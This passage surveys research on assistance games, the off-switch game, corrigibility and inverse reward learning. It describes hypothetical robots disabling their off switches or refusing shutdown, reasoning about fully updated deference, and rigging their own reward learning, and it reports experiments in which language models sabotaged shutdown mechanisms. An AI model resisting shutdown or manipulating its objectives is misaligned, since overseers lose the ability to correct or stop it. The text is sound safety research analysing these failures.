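A designer could program a two-stage robot to start with the crust, but would have to think of that rule and every similar one in advance. In the joint problem, such behaviour follows from maximising the return. None of Shah's three examples requires Alice to teach, because the comparison treats her behaviour as part of the environment, as Fern and colleagues did. The benefits of planning and learning together are therefore more robust than those of pragmatic interpretation, which depend on how well the robot has guessed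 the person's strategy. However, the comparison concerns ideal agents, and Shah acknowledged that the paper did not address how to build one and that planning over every reward a person might have is computationally intractable.

### Is "serve θ" just another fixed objective?

An assistance game arguably only moves the fixed objective up a level. The robot maximises the return under θ instead of a written reward, and nothing it observes can change that. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the robot "always has the fixed objective of optimizing reward for the human". Yet they end the same paper by suggesting that the best response to Wiener's warning is to give the machine no specific purpose at all.

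The objection is right about the formula, but the action the robot should take under it depends on facts about the person. The household robot whose designer forgot to penalise broken plates will carry the full stack no matter how often it sees its owner make two careful trips. In an assistance game, those trips are evidence about θ and can change what the robot does. The designer's job is also easier, because Θ only needs to include the right penalty somewhere between 0 and 20,000.

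However, the robot's conclusions now depend on three other things that the designer fixes in advance:

- **The set of possible θ.** If no reward in Θ gives any weight to noise, a robot that runs the dishwasher at midnight can't learn that noise matters. It has to attribute the owner's complaints to something else.
- **The prior.** A reward that starts with a probability of zero stays there, and one that starts with a tiny probability may need more evidence than the owner will ever provide.
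- **The human model.** If the designer gives the robot only one, the robot can't conclude from the evidence that this model is wrong.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues hoped for machines that "provably converge to the right purpose", but such a proof holds only if these assumptions are accurate enough. Otherwise the robot may become certain of the wrong θ and stop asking questions. That certainty also affects whether it would let a person switch it off. The weakness raised in the objection is therefore real, but it is not a reason to prefer a written reward, because a designer who leaves out noise when listing possible rewards is unlikely to have included it when writing a single one.

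Hadfield-Menell told Filan that assistance games were primarily an analytical tool, and that building current AI systems as solutions to such games would not by itself meaningfully reduce existential risk. He thought the inference methods of 2021 could not track uncertainty about objectives well enough for systems capable of posing an existential threat.

Cooperative IRL also assumes that there is only one person, that this person knows θ from the start, and that θ never changes. Later work has relaxed some of these assumptions. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a robot that helps someone choose repeatedly among options whose payoffs the person is still learning. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) allows the person's preferences to change from one round to the next, but only within a fixed, finite list.

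## Whether an uncertain machine accepts being switched off, from 2016

A robot that is unsure what its owner wants has a reason to watch the owner and sometimes to ask questions. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, worked out when it also has a reason to let the owner switch it off. Alan Turing, in a 1951 radio talk, imagined people keeping machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. A machine with a fixed objective has a reason to prevent this, even if nobody programmed it to value its own survival, because it usually can't achieve the objective once it is off.

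### The game and its proof

The robot is considering an action that is worth U to the person. The person knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once without giving the person a say, for example by disabling its off switch. This is worth U.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can announce the action and wait. The person then either lets it go ahead, which is worth U, or switches it off, which is worth 0.

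The robot scores every outcome by its value to the person. A rational person allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so waiting produces whichever is larger, U or 0. Its expected value is E[max(U,0)]. Now, max(U,0) is never less than U, so its average is at least E[U]. It is also never less than 0, so its average is at least 0. Therefore

E[max(U,0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The right-hand side is the best the robot can do without the person. If the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, waiting is strictly better. For action A in the earlier example, worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −10 otherwise, waiting raises the expected value from 4 to 7. Waiting can't make the robot's choice worse, because the person always decides correctly and waiting carries no penalty.

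The proof assumes that whether the robot is switched off depends on U. If lightning were as likely to cut the power before a good action as before a bad one, waiting would be worth only a fraction of E[U], and the robot would do at least as well by acting or switching itself off. A robot that expects its owner to use the switch at random, regardless of U, therefore has no positive incentive to keep the switch.

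The robot's incentive to wait grows with its uncertainty about U. If its belief about U is a normal distribution with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, waiting is worth 0.08 more than acting. With a standard deviation of 3, it is worth 0.76 more. A designer could strengthen the incentive by making the robot more uncertain than the evidence justifies, but in simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this made the robot less useful because it became worse at choosing which action to propose. The loss was larger when there were more actions to choose from.

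### When the person makes mistakes

A self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler a big red off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this example to show that deference also depends on how good the person's decisions are. Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability p, where p is more than 0.5, and −10 otherwise. The person makes the wrong decision with probability ε, whether the action is good or bad. Then

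- acting is worth 10p − 10(1 − p) = 10(2p − 1)
- waiting is worth 10p(1 − ε) − 10(1 − p)ε = 10(p − ε)

and the gain from waiting is

10[(1 − p) − ε]

If the robot acts, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p. The person makes one with probability ε, so the robot waits only if ε is less than 1 − p. With p = 0.7 and ε = 0.1, waiting is worth 6 and acting is worth 4, so the robot waits. If p rises to 0.95, waiting is worth 8.5 and acting is worth 9, so it acts. A robot that is certain its action is right will act without waiting if the person has any chance of making a mistake.

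Comparing error rates works here only because a good action gains as much as a bad one loses. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allowed any belief about U and any pattern of human error. In their model, the gain from waiting instead of acting is

(probability of a bad action) × (its average loss) × (chance that the person stops it) − (probability of a good action) × (its average gain) × (chance that the person stops it)

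Suppose the action gains 10 with probability 0.9 and loses 50 with probability 0.1, and the person errs 20% of the time. Acting has an expected value of 4 and waiting for the person to decide has 6.2, so the robot should wait even though the person errs twice as often as the robot would by acting. If good actions gained far more than bad ones lost, the robot might overrule a person who was more reliable than it was. The formula is exact given the robot's beliefs, but it doesn't model how the robot learned them.

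People may also err less when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled this with the Boltzmann formula, so that the person allows the action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βU)). For a normal belief with mean μ and variance σ², they proved that the gain from waiting over the better of the other two options is

σ² × (average slope of the permission probability) − |μ| × (probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess)

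The first term is what the robot gains because the person is more likely to allow better actions. This gain grows with the variance and shrinks if the person is unreliable. The second term is what the robot would lose if the person's decision had nothing to do with U.

### Fully updated deference

The gain formula also explains the best-known objection to this approach, the problem of *fully updated deference*. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes it as a reply to Russell's group from Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and two colleagues had written in 2015 about how to make a machine *corrigible*, or roughly, willing to accept correction and shut down when told to.

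As the robot learns what the person wants, 1 − p shrinks towards zero, but the person's error rate, ε, stays the same. With ε = 0.05, the gain from waiting is 2.5 at p = 0.7, zero at p = 0.95 and −0.4 at p = 0.99. Once the robot expects to learn nothing more from the person, it has no reason to defer. Even if some doubt remains, it acts on its average estimate.

Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The AI is uncertain only about the colour.

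The problem can arise much earlier if the robot has another way to learn. Suppose p = 0.7 and ε = 0.1, so that waiting has an expected payoff of 6, and suppose studying the person would reveal U but reduce the payoff by 0.5. A robot that could disable its switch, study the person and then decide would expect 7 − 0.5 = 6.5. Hadfield-Menell, Russell and their co-authors acknowledge this possibility in their conclusion, where they call it an important limitation that pressing the switch is the only source of information in their game. They suggest looking for robot policies that work with many kinds of human behaviour.

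Their paper contains two partial replies to the objection. First, if the robot does know what is best, overruling a person's mistake helps that person, as with the toddler. Second, a robot that knows someone's preferences perfectly may still lack some fact about the world. It may know how much its owner minds broken plates but not that the kitchen floor is wet, so it still has a reason to let the owner stop it. In the formula, p covers uncertainty about facts as well as preferences. This second reply weakens as the robot becomes better informed than its owner.

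The objection seems right about the incentive. How much harm this does depends on whether the robot's confidence is justified. Suppose the robot estimates that p = 0.99, but only 60% of such actions are good. With ε = 0.05, it calculates that acting is worth 9.8 and waiting 9.4, so it acts. The true values are 2 and 5.5, so waiting would have been better. An off switch matters most in cases like this, but the robot's uncertainty is too small to make it wait.

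### Obedience and wrong models

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues, 2017) also examines what happens when the robot's model is wrong. A person repeatedly gives orders, and the robot infers a reward from them before deciding whether to obey. For example, a car should give up control to an owner who thinks it is going too fast in the snow, but it should not let a child switch to manual driving by accident.

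With a correct model, a robot that plans with the posterior mean does at least as well on average as one that always obeys. The two behave identically only if the person never gives a wrong order. As the robot learns, it becomes less obedient, until it follows only the best orders. A less reliable person leaves the robot more room to improve on always obeying, but the robot also learns more slowly from that person's orders.

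Milli and colleagues then gave simulated robots the wrong list of features. Robots with missing features disobeyed too often and could do worse than a blindly obedient robot. Those with extra, irrelevant features were more obedient than they needed to be, because a longer list let them explain more orders as reasonable, but they eventually did as well as possible.

A wrong estimate of the person's reliability, β, was less of a problem for a robot that used the single reward that made the person's orders most probable. The error only multiplies all the inferred weights by the same number, which doesn't change the best action. The Bayesian robot is optimal when its model is correct, but a wrong β can change which action it chooses because its prior fixes the scale of the weights.

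The researchers also found a way to detect missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders. For each one, it infers a reward from that order alone and checks whether the order is the best choice under that reward. With the right features, orders should nearly always pass this check. If they often fail, the robot stays obedient. In the simulations, this helped robots with missing features and did no harm to the others. Milli and colleagues concluded that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience for now.

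The check can miss other errors. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a hypothetical robot that can't tell a good action from a bad one and always performs the bad one. When the person orders the good action, the robot believes it predicted the order perfectly, so it passes the check and then performs the bad action indefinitely. If the good action is shutting down, the robot never shuts down.

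Carey's main example has a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. One time in ten, a programmer gets a sign wrong, so that the robot values the risky action at 2 or 54. The faulty robot is still uncertain about the reward, but it prefers the risky action either way, so no order can stop it from taking that action. In 5% of cases the robot is faulty and the action is disastrous, which lowers the average reward by 2.5. The other 95% can add at most 1.9, so the robot is harmful on average, whatever the person orders. A shutdown button doesn't help if the robot decides for itself whether to respond.

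Carey compared several remedies:

- **Hard-coded shutdown.** The person orders the safe action and shuts the robot down if it does something else. This is worth 0.9 on average, but it fails if the robot can avoid the situations in which the button works.
- **A large reward for shutting down.** The faulty robot now shuts down, but so does the working one.
- **Compensation for the reward lost by shutting down.** The robot leaves the button alone if avoiding it costs anything. If it gains even slightly by avoiding the button, for example by using its parts for something else, it does so.

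The cases use invented numbers, so they show that such failures can happen, but not how often. They also show that the deference theorem needs a correct prior and reward model as well as uncertainty. Carey objected that a shutdown button should work even when the rest of the program fails, and recommended a small shutdown module that programmers can verify separately, in a system with no incentive to remove it.

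Even when the robot's list of possible goals is correct, the person may be unable to correct the robot. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* shows that ordinary IRL has an *inference ceiling* when the best action for the true goal is also best for another goal. Suppose the only best action for an owner who minds breakages is to make two trips, while an indifferent owner has two equally good actions, one of which is making two trips. If the two owners are equally likely and both act perfectly, seeing two trips raises the probability of the first owner from 1/2 only to 1/(1 + 1/2) = 2/3. If that probability started at 10%, it would rise to only 18%, and the robot might carry on as before.

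### Choosing what to learn

A machine that learns its objective while acting may be able to influence what it learns. Armstrong (2015) pointed out in *Motivated Value Selection* that an agent that updates its values is also selecting its future values. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) developed this into a mathematical theory in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*.

In one example, a child will adopt whatever career a parent recommends. Being a banker is worth 10 under the banker's reward function, and being a doctor is worth 1 under the doctor's. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", asking the mother brings more reward. This remains true if asking her lowers the reward by 1 under both functions, since 9 is still more than 1. The child then accepts a certain loss under either reward function to end up with the one that is easier to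 satisfy.

Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process *riggable*. In an *unriggable* process, no policy can change the expected reward function that the agent will learn. An unriggable process prevents some losses of this kind, but not all manipulation. Suppose a coin decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent can secretly arrange to be rewarded when its opponent wins. Each colour still has a 50% chance of being rewarded, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will arrange this because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

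To rule this out, the process must be *uninfluenceable*, meaning that the reward depends only on facts about the world that the agent can discover but not change. As a formula,

P(R | history) = sum over possible worlds μ of P(R | μ) × P(μ | history)

Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable. The converse holds for the expected reward if one allows a large enough set of possible worlds.

A counterfactual can make any process uninfluenceable. A machine told to maximise the reward that someone will write on a note an hour from now could write the note itself. It gains nothing by doing so if it must instead maximise the reward that the person would have written had the machine never been turned on.

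Armstrong and colleagues tested this on a small grid, with money in one square and a stethoscope in another. The ordinary learner adopts the answer of whichever parent it asks first, and weights the two careers equally if it asks neither. The counterfactual learner uses what the mother would say, which the researchers treated as correct.

| Parents' answers | Ordinary learner, by its own count | Ordinary learner, true reward | Counterfactual learner |
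|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each answer equally likely, independently | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Always the same answer, banker or doctor equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the ordinary learner walks to the mother for an answer it already has. In the second, it avoids asking because the answer would remove the half-weight it gives to the money. In the third, it asks the father because he is closer, although only the mother's answer counts.

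An ideal assistance game is uninfluenceable, because the person's θ is fixed at the start and the robot can only discover it. This protection depends on the robot's model of the person. Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −10 otherwise, so its expected value is 4, and a leading question gets a "yes" 95% of the time regardless. A robot that takes every "yes" as proof that the action is good expects 9.5 from asking the leading question and 7 from asking an honest one. The leading question is actually worth 0.95 × 4 = 3.8, so a robot that models the answers correctly has no reason to ask it.

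Armstrong and colleagues note that a process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs. Designers therefore have to settle much in advance, including what counts as asking a parent. This conflicts with the usual reason for wanting an off switch, that designers may discover their mistakes later.

### Deferring after learning from choices

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) added a learning stage to the off-switch game. The person first sends the robot a list of choices, such as risotto with 6.5 units of butter over risotto with 3.5. The robot uses these to estimate a probability distribution over the person's tastes. It then decides whether to make a new recipe, keep the best known one or let the person choose. The person's judgements contain random noise, so similar recipes are easy to confuse.

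"The Off-Switch Game" proves that letting a person decide whether to switch it off is never worse for a robot than acting immediately or switching itself off, if the person makes no mistakes. If the person does make mistakes, a robot that is certain of its action's value to them never defers. A robot must therefore be uncertain to defer to a fallible person, and even then it may not defer if the person is too unreliable. If each message has a downside, a robot that is certain does not defer even to a perfect person, because the answer can't improve its decision.

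The researchers also ran 1,000 simulations with 30 noisy choices in each. Robots that used a single best estimate never deferred, while those with even a rough approximation of the posterior sometimes did. The simulations illustrate the proof more than they test it, because a robot that treats its estimate as exact has no uncertainty by design.

Benavoli and colleagues conclude that designers should not use models that provide only point estimates, such as ordinary neural networks. This conclusion goes further than their proof, which assumes a robot that maximises expected utility and has no separate rule requiring it to ask. They also treat any failure to defer as disabling the off switch, although a robot that starts without asking might still stop when told. Their model has only one exchange and assumes that both players know the correct prior.

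### Preferences that leave some options unranked

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), the same researchers questioned another assumption, that a person can rank every pair of options. Someone who cares about several things may have no fixed way to trade one off against another. Their preferences are then *incomplete*, meaning that some pairs of options have no ranking. For example, they might be unable to say whether a quick but noisy dishwasher cycle is better than a slow, quiet one.

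If made to choose, this person may pick the quick cycle on one day and the quiet one on another. A robot that assumes a single utility function interprets the change as a mistake. It then wrongly judges the person to be unreliable, and a robot with no uncertainty won't defer to someone it considers unreliable.

The proposed remedy is to let the person answer that they can't compare two options, and to give the robot a separate utility function for each thing the person cares about. Benavoli and colleagues proved that, if the person is rational, no other option is better than deferring, whether or not the robot is uncertain. The robot still need not defer, because some of its options may also be impossible to compare. If the person makes real mistakes and the robot has no uncertainty, deferring is still always worse than another option. Incomplete preferences can therefore replace uncertainty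 only if the person is rational. Otherwise they supplement it by preventing the robot from mistaking indecision for error.

The researchers propose a stricter rule for shutdown. They cite experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which language models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. They also cite a theorem by Thornley, which shows that a robot discriminating enough to be useful will often have a preference about whether its shutdown button is pressed. A robot that prefers the button unpressed will try to prevent people from pressing it, and one that prefers it pressed will try to get it pressed.

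A designer could give the robot a bonus for obeying the instruction, whether it is to shut down or to keep running. Suppose the bonus is 100 and each unfinished task is worth 30. The robot shuts down if it has three tasks left, which are worth 90, but resists if it has four, which are worth 120. An infinite bonus would prevent this, but every option that earned it would then have infinite value, so the robot could no longer tell good work from bad.

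Benavoli and colleagues solve this with a *lexicographic* preference, in which the robot compares options first by whether they follow the shutdown instruction and considers the task only to break ties. They prove that such a robot neither blocks nor causes a shutdown against the person's wishes, and can still rank its tasks. They recommend building this priority in because a robot might not learn it correctly from examples. For instance, if the training data left out the person's instructions, the robot would learn to prefer whichever outcome was more common.

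The proof assumes that the robot knows what the instruction is and which actions follow it. Absolute priorities are hard to apply when outcomes are uncertain. For example, a robot with an absolute ban on killing could never drive a car, since every journey carries some risk of killing someone. The researchers argue that shutdown is easier to handle because the instruction is clear and people can prepare for it, as when a pilot takes over from an autopilot. But if the robot were unsure whether it would receive or correctly carry out a later instruction, it might give up any amount of useful work to make compliance slightly more likely.

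## What behaviour can and cannot reveal about goals, from 2016

A robot that is confident about what its owner wants has little reason to defer, so it matters whether watching people can justify that confidence. Sometimes several rewards lead to exactly the same behaviour, and the robot can't choose between them however long it watches. Researchers call this *partial identifiability*. The robot's assumptions may also be wrong, especially its model of how people behave, which researchers call *misspecification*. More observations can then make the robot more certain of the wrong reward.

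### Different rewards, same behaviour

The zero reward, which makes every policy optimal, is an obvious example of a wrong reward that fits. *Potential shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999, produces less obvious ones. It gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ to

R′(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Three states are enough to show the effect in the dinner table example: all the plates are on the table, half of them have moved, or the task is over. Carrying the full stack earns 7 on average and ends the task. Let Φ be 10 for the half-moved state and 0 for the other two, with γ = 0.8.

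| Action | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Carry the full stack | 7 | 7 |
| Carry half | 0 | 0 + 0.8 × 10 = 8 |
| Carry the rest | 10 | 10 − 10 = 0 |

Under the shaped reward, two trips are worth 8 + 0.8 × 0 = 8, the same as before, so the owner still makes two trips. Yet the shaped reward seems to describe someone who wants half the plates moved and doesn't care about the rest. Shaping with any potential leaves the owner's best choice unchanged, because the amount added to the return when the owner enters a state is subtracted when the owner leaves it. Only the potential of the starting state remains, and it is the same for every policy.

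A second ambiguity arises because different rewards can have the same average. The full stack averages 7 because it earns 10 nine times in ten and loses 20 otherwise. If the reward can depend on the action as well as the result, a stack that earns 5 when it arrives and 25 when it breaks also averages 7. An owner with this reward would prefer the plates to break, but acts just like the careful one.

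How much else remains open depends on how the person acts. If the owner always picks the best action and cares only about the final result, two trips reveal only that p, the penalty for breaking the plates, is at least as large as k, the reward for clearing the table. A Boltzmann owner reveals more, because the frequency of mistakes shows how costly they are:

log(P(two trips) / P(full stack)) = β × (Q(two trips) − Q(full stack))

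If β is known to be 1 and the owner makes two trips on 73% of evenings, the difference in value is 1. This gives 0.8k − (0.9k − 0.1p) = 1, or p = k + 10. The observer now has an equation instead of an inequality, but it isn't enough to determine both k and p.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, found every reward that fits a person who maximises reward plus λ times the entropy of their choices. This is the human model behind maximum causal entropy IRL. For an observed policy π, the fitting rewards are

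R(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (expected v in the next state)

where v can be any list of numbers with one entry per state. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 40 unknown rewards. The four probabilities in each state add up to one, so the policy supplies only 30 independent numbers, and ten remain free. Cao and colleagues also give conditions under which one environment is enough, extending results that Kim and colleagues published in 2021. One such case is a reward that stays the same throughout a task of fixed length. Near the deadline there is little future left to plan for, so the person's choices mostly reflect immediate rewards.

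In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) compared the three standard models of a human demonstrator: optimal, Boltzmann and maximum-entropy. They proved that the behaviour of a Boltzmann or maximum-entropy demonstrator determines the reward up to potential shaping and changes that keep each action's average reward in each state the same. All the rewards that fit such a demonstrator rank policies in the same order, so a robot that stays in the same environment can use any of them. The rewards that fit an optimal demonstrator agree on which policies are best, but usually not on how to rank the others. They agree on the best policies only if the demonstrator takes every optimal action some of the time, because someone who always picks the same one of two equally good actions cannot be distinguished from someone who thinks the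 other is worse.

### When the robot moves to another kitchen

The harmless ambiguity can become dangerous when the environment changes. In a kitchen with heavier plates, the full stack might fall half the time. The careful owner would value carrying it at 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5. But the plate-smashing reward is also consistent with everything the robot saw in the first kitchen. A robot that had inferred that reward would value carrying the full stack at 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 25 = 15 and prefer it to two trips, which are worth 8.

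Shaping can lead to the wrong behaviour when the discount factor changes. In a bigger house, where every trip takes three times as long, the discount per trip is 0.8³, or 0.51. Two trips are now worth 5.1 to the owner, who would rather carry the full stack for 7. But the shaped reward still gives 8 immediately for the first trip, so the robot makes two trips.

Skalse and Abate proved that this can happen with all three human models, however small the change. They measure the difference between rewards on a scale from 0, for rewards that rank all policies identically, to 1, the greatest possible difference. If any transition probability changes, some rewards that fit the old behaviour equally well differ by 1 in the new environment. The same happens if the discount factor changes, provided that actions affect what happens next.

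A tiny change is enough because the plate-smashing reward could be more extreme, with −13 for a stack that arrives and 187 for one that breaks. The average is still 7 when one stack in ten falls. If the rate rises to 11%, the average becomes 9 and the robot switches to the full stack. A prior that makes such enormous rewards unlikely would remove this particular danger. The theorem shows that good behaviour in a new place isn't guaranteed, but it doesn't establish how often a practical algorithm would choose a bad reward.

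Economists have the same problem when they predict the effects of a new policy. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a tax on financial trades. Predicting its effects requires knowing what investors want from trading, not just how they trade without the tax.

### Watching the same person in two places

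The change that exposes an ambiguity can also resolve it. Suppose the Boltzmann owner also works in a kitchen with a slippery floor, where the full stack falls one time in five, and makes two trips there on 98.2% of evenings. The difference in value is then 4. This difference equals 0.8k − (0.8k − 0.2p) = 0.2p, so the penalty p must be 20. The first kitchen gave p = k + 10, so k is 10, and the observer has recovered both rewards. The estimate depends on counting mistakes that happen about once in 56 evenings, so the observer would need to watch for a long time.

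Cao and colleagues proved a general version of this. If the same reward guides behaviour under two discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, an observer can recover it up to a constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains "sufficiently different" in terms of shaping. The observer cannot recover the reward this way if shaping it one way in the first environment and another way in the second could produce the same reward in both.

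Rolland and colleagues turned this into a test a computer can run. Each of the two environments has its own version of Cao and colleagues' formula, with its own unknown v, and both versions must give the same reward. With 10 states and 4 actions, this makes 40 linear equations in 20 unknowns. The reward is recoverable up to a constant exactly when the equations leave only one unknown free. Limiting the reward to a weighted sum of a few features makes recovery easier, but a short list of features is more likely to omit something the person cares about.

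Some preferences stay hidden no matter how many environments a person is observed in. Rolland and colleagues show that the reward can never be fully recovered if part of the situation, such as the weather, changes in a way that nobody's actions affect. A person who loves sunshine and one who hates it may act identically, since neither can do anything about it. This doesn't matter if the robot can't change the weather either, but it could matter for something like the temperature of a building, if the tenants had no control over the heating and the robot did.

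The method also requires the right discount factor. If the observer in the two kitchens assumes 0.9 when the owner uses 0.8, the first kitchen gives 0.1p = 1 and the second gives 0.1k + 0.2p = 4. The solution is k = 20 and p = 10, which swaps the true values of the two rewards but still fits the behaviour in both kitchens. A robot using these values would carry a stack that can't be split, even with a half chance of dropping it, because it would calculate an expected gain of 5 when the owner's true rewards give an expected loss of 5.

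*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) reports a similar result. In a toy problem with two experts, every guess at their discount factors led to a reward that reproduced their behaviour. About 40% of these rewards did badly on new tasks.

### Any reward fits any behaviour

So far, the observer has known how the person turns goals into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied the case where the observer lacks this knowledge. They describe a person as a pair (p,R), where R is a reward and p is now a *planner*, a rule that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, habits and biases. A pair explains the observed policy π if p(R) = π.

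Their theorem states that for every policy and every reward, there is a planner that connects the two. The proof takes one line, because a planner that ignores the reward and always produces π will do. Behaviour therefore rules out no reward at all unless one assumes something about the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann then construct three explanations that fit any behaviour perfectly and are useless as guides to what a person wants:

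- **The person wants nothing.** The reward is zero everywhere, and the planner produces the observed policy regardless.
- **The person wants to do exactly what they do.** Each action they take earns 1 and every other action earns 0. The planner picks the highest immediate reward.
- **The person wants the opposite and always fails.** Each action they take earns −1 and every other action earns 0. The planner picks the lowest immediate reward.

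If the first explanation of the owner who makes two trips is right, the robot can do anything with the plates. If the second is right, even the owner's slips are deliberate, so a helpful robot should preserve them. If the third is right, the robot should do anything the owner wouldn't. One can also reverse the sensible explanation, so that the owner wants broken plates but is completely incompetent at breaking them.

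More environments don't help, because the policy can already cover every situation and each of these explanations reproduces it in full. The harm can be large, because whatever the robot does, there is a reward under which its regret is at least half the greatest regret any policy could have.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by preferring the simpler one, but this does not rule out the useless explanations. They are among the simplest when simplicity is measured as Armstrong and Mindermann measured it, by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. This holds even though a wildly incompetent plate-breaker sounds like a complicated theory.

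Suppose the shortest program for everything a person would do is a million bits long. No explanation can be much shorter than that, because a short extra instruction to apply the planner to the reward is enough to produce the whole policy. The three useless explanations add only a few lines to the million-bit program, such as "reward 1 for whatever the policy does", so they are close to the minimum length. Reversing a sensible explanation takes two minus signs, so the reversed version is almost the same length as the original.

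A sensible explanation is probably longer than a useless one, because it has to separate what the person wants from the mistakes they make, and the policy alone doesn't contain this information. For example, irrelevant numbers can influence how much people will pay for something, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation has to quantify every such bias. People from different cultures also disagree about what counts as a mistake, and even one person's answers can change from one occasion to another. If the sensible explanation needs 100 more bits than a useless one, a prior that halves the probability for each extra bit makes it 2¹⁰⁰ times less likely.

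Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the useless explanations are simple, but only conjecture that the sensible ones are longer. Both claims also depend on the programming language. One could invent a language in which the correct explanation is a single zero, but doing so would require already knowing that explanation. Simplicity therefore seems unable to replace an assumption about how people think.

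### Assumptions that people share

Russell doubts that the theorem matters much in practice. Garry Kasparov won a game against the chess computer Deep Blue in 1997, and it would be ridiculous to suppose that he was trying to lose. The moves don't make this ridiculous, though. A parent playing chess with a small child may well try to lose and fail, because the child misses every opportunity. People tell the cases apart because they know what prize money is and how parents treat children.

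Armstrong and Mindermann call such background knowledge *normative assumptions*. People often agree about what others want and where they went wrong, so they must share many of these assumptions. A machine could learn them from human writing, which is full of descriptions of what people did and why. Even GPT-3, a language model from 2020, gave sensible answers about Kasparov's aims, both when told he was playing for $700,000 and when told he was encouraging his daughter.

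This reply doesn't refute the theorem, because the machine is using human judgements as well as behaviour, but it makes the theorem much less alarming, since such judgements are plentiful. However, people describe their goals incompletely, and the writing covers only situations that somebody has thought about. A machine may also use a word like "flourishing" correctly in text without applying it to the same things in the world that people do.

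### What happens when the assumptions are wrong

Steinhardt and Evans collected examples of how a reasonable-looking model of human behaviour can mislead a robot about what people want. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a robot that assumes people know everything relevant concludes that the person wanted a walk. If someone keeps forgetting and resetting their passwords, the robot infers that they enjoy resetting them. The model may also be wrong about what counts as an action. If a pilot hits back at an attacker by reflex, it is unclear whether this is a choice that reveals anything about the pilot's values.

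The most detailed example is about procrastination. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Working lowers her utility by 1, finishing earns her an unknown reward R, and each day of delay lowers her utility by a tiny amount. Alice does the task on the last day, whereas a perfectly rational person would do it on the first day or not at all.

*Hyperbolic discounting* can explain this. Under this model, something t days away counts for 1/(1 + t) of its value, so a short delay matters a lot if it starts today and very little if it starts next week. If R is 3.6 and arrives two days after Alice works, working today is worth −1 + 3.6/3 = 0.2 to her and working tomorrow is worth −1/2 + 3.6/4 = 0.4, so she waits. Tomorrow she makes the same calculation and waits again. On the last day, the only alternative to working is to get nothing, so she works.

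Steinhardt and Evans ran Bayesian inference on Alice's choices with two human models. The first assumed that she was rational apart from random mistakes. After she had waited six days, it assigned a very high probability to the task not being worth the effort to her. When she finished it after all, the estimate of R rose only to about where it had started, because the model treated the whole sequence as random. The second model allowed for hyperbolic discounting and never assigned a high probability to her not caring. Allowing for this one bias prevented the error, but the researchers had to know about it beforehand.

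Good predictions do not guarantee that the inferred reward is right. Suppose someone spends 99 days on boring work to achieve something important on day 100. A model in which they enjoy boring work predicts 99% of their actions. A model that correctly identifies the goal, but is slightly wrong about how the person pursues it, could easily predict fewer of their actions. An algorithm that chooses the model with the best predictions would then infer the wrong goal.

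In 2019, Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases from data instead of listing them, learning the human model and the reward in separate steps. According to Skalse and Abate, Shah's team concluded that the approach faces significant practical difficulties. Armstrong and Mindermann thought this kind of approach was promising if the learned planner starts close to noisy rationality and then adapts to the person, because the starting point supplies the missing assumption.

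Chan, Critch and Dragan argued in 2021 that irrationality can both hinder and help reward inference. They tested many models of human behaviour from psychology and found that a wrong model can lead to large errors in the inferred reward, which shrink as the model improves. Irrationality can help an observer who models the mistakes correctly, as with the Boltzmann owner, whose mistakes revealed more than perfect choices would have.

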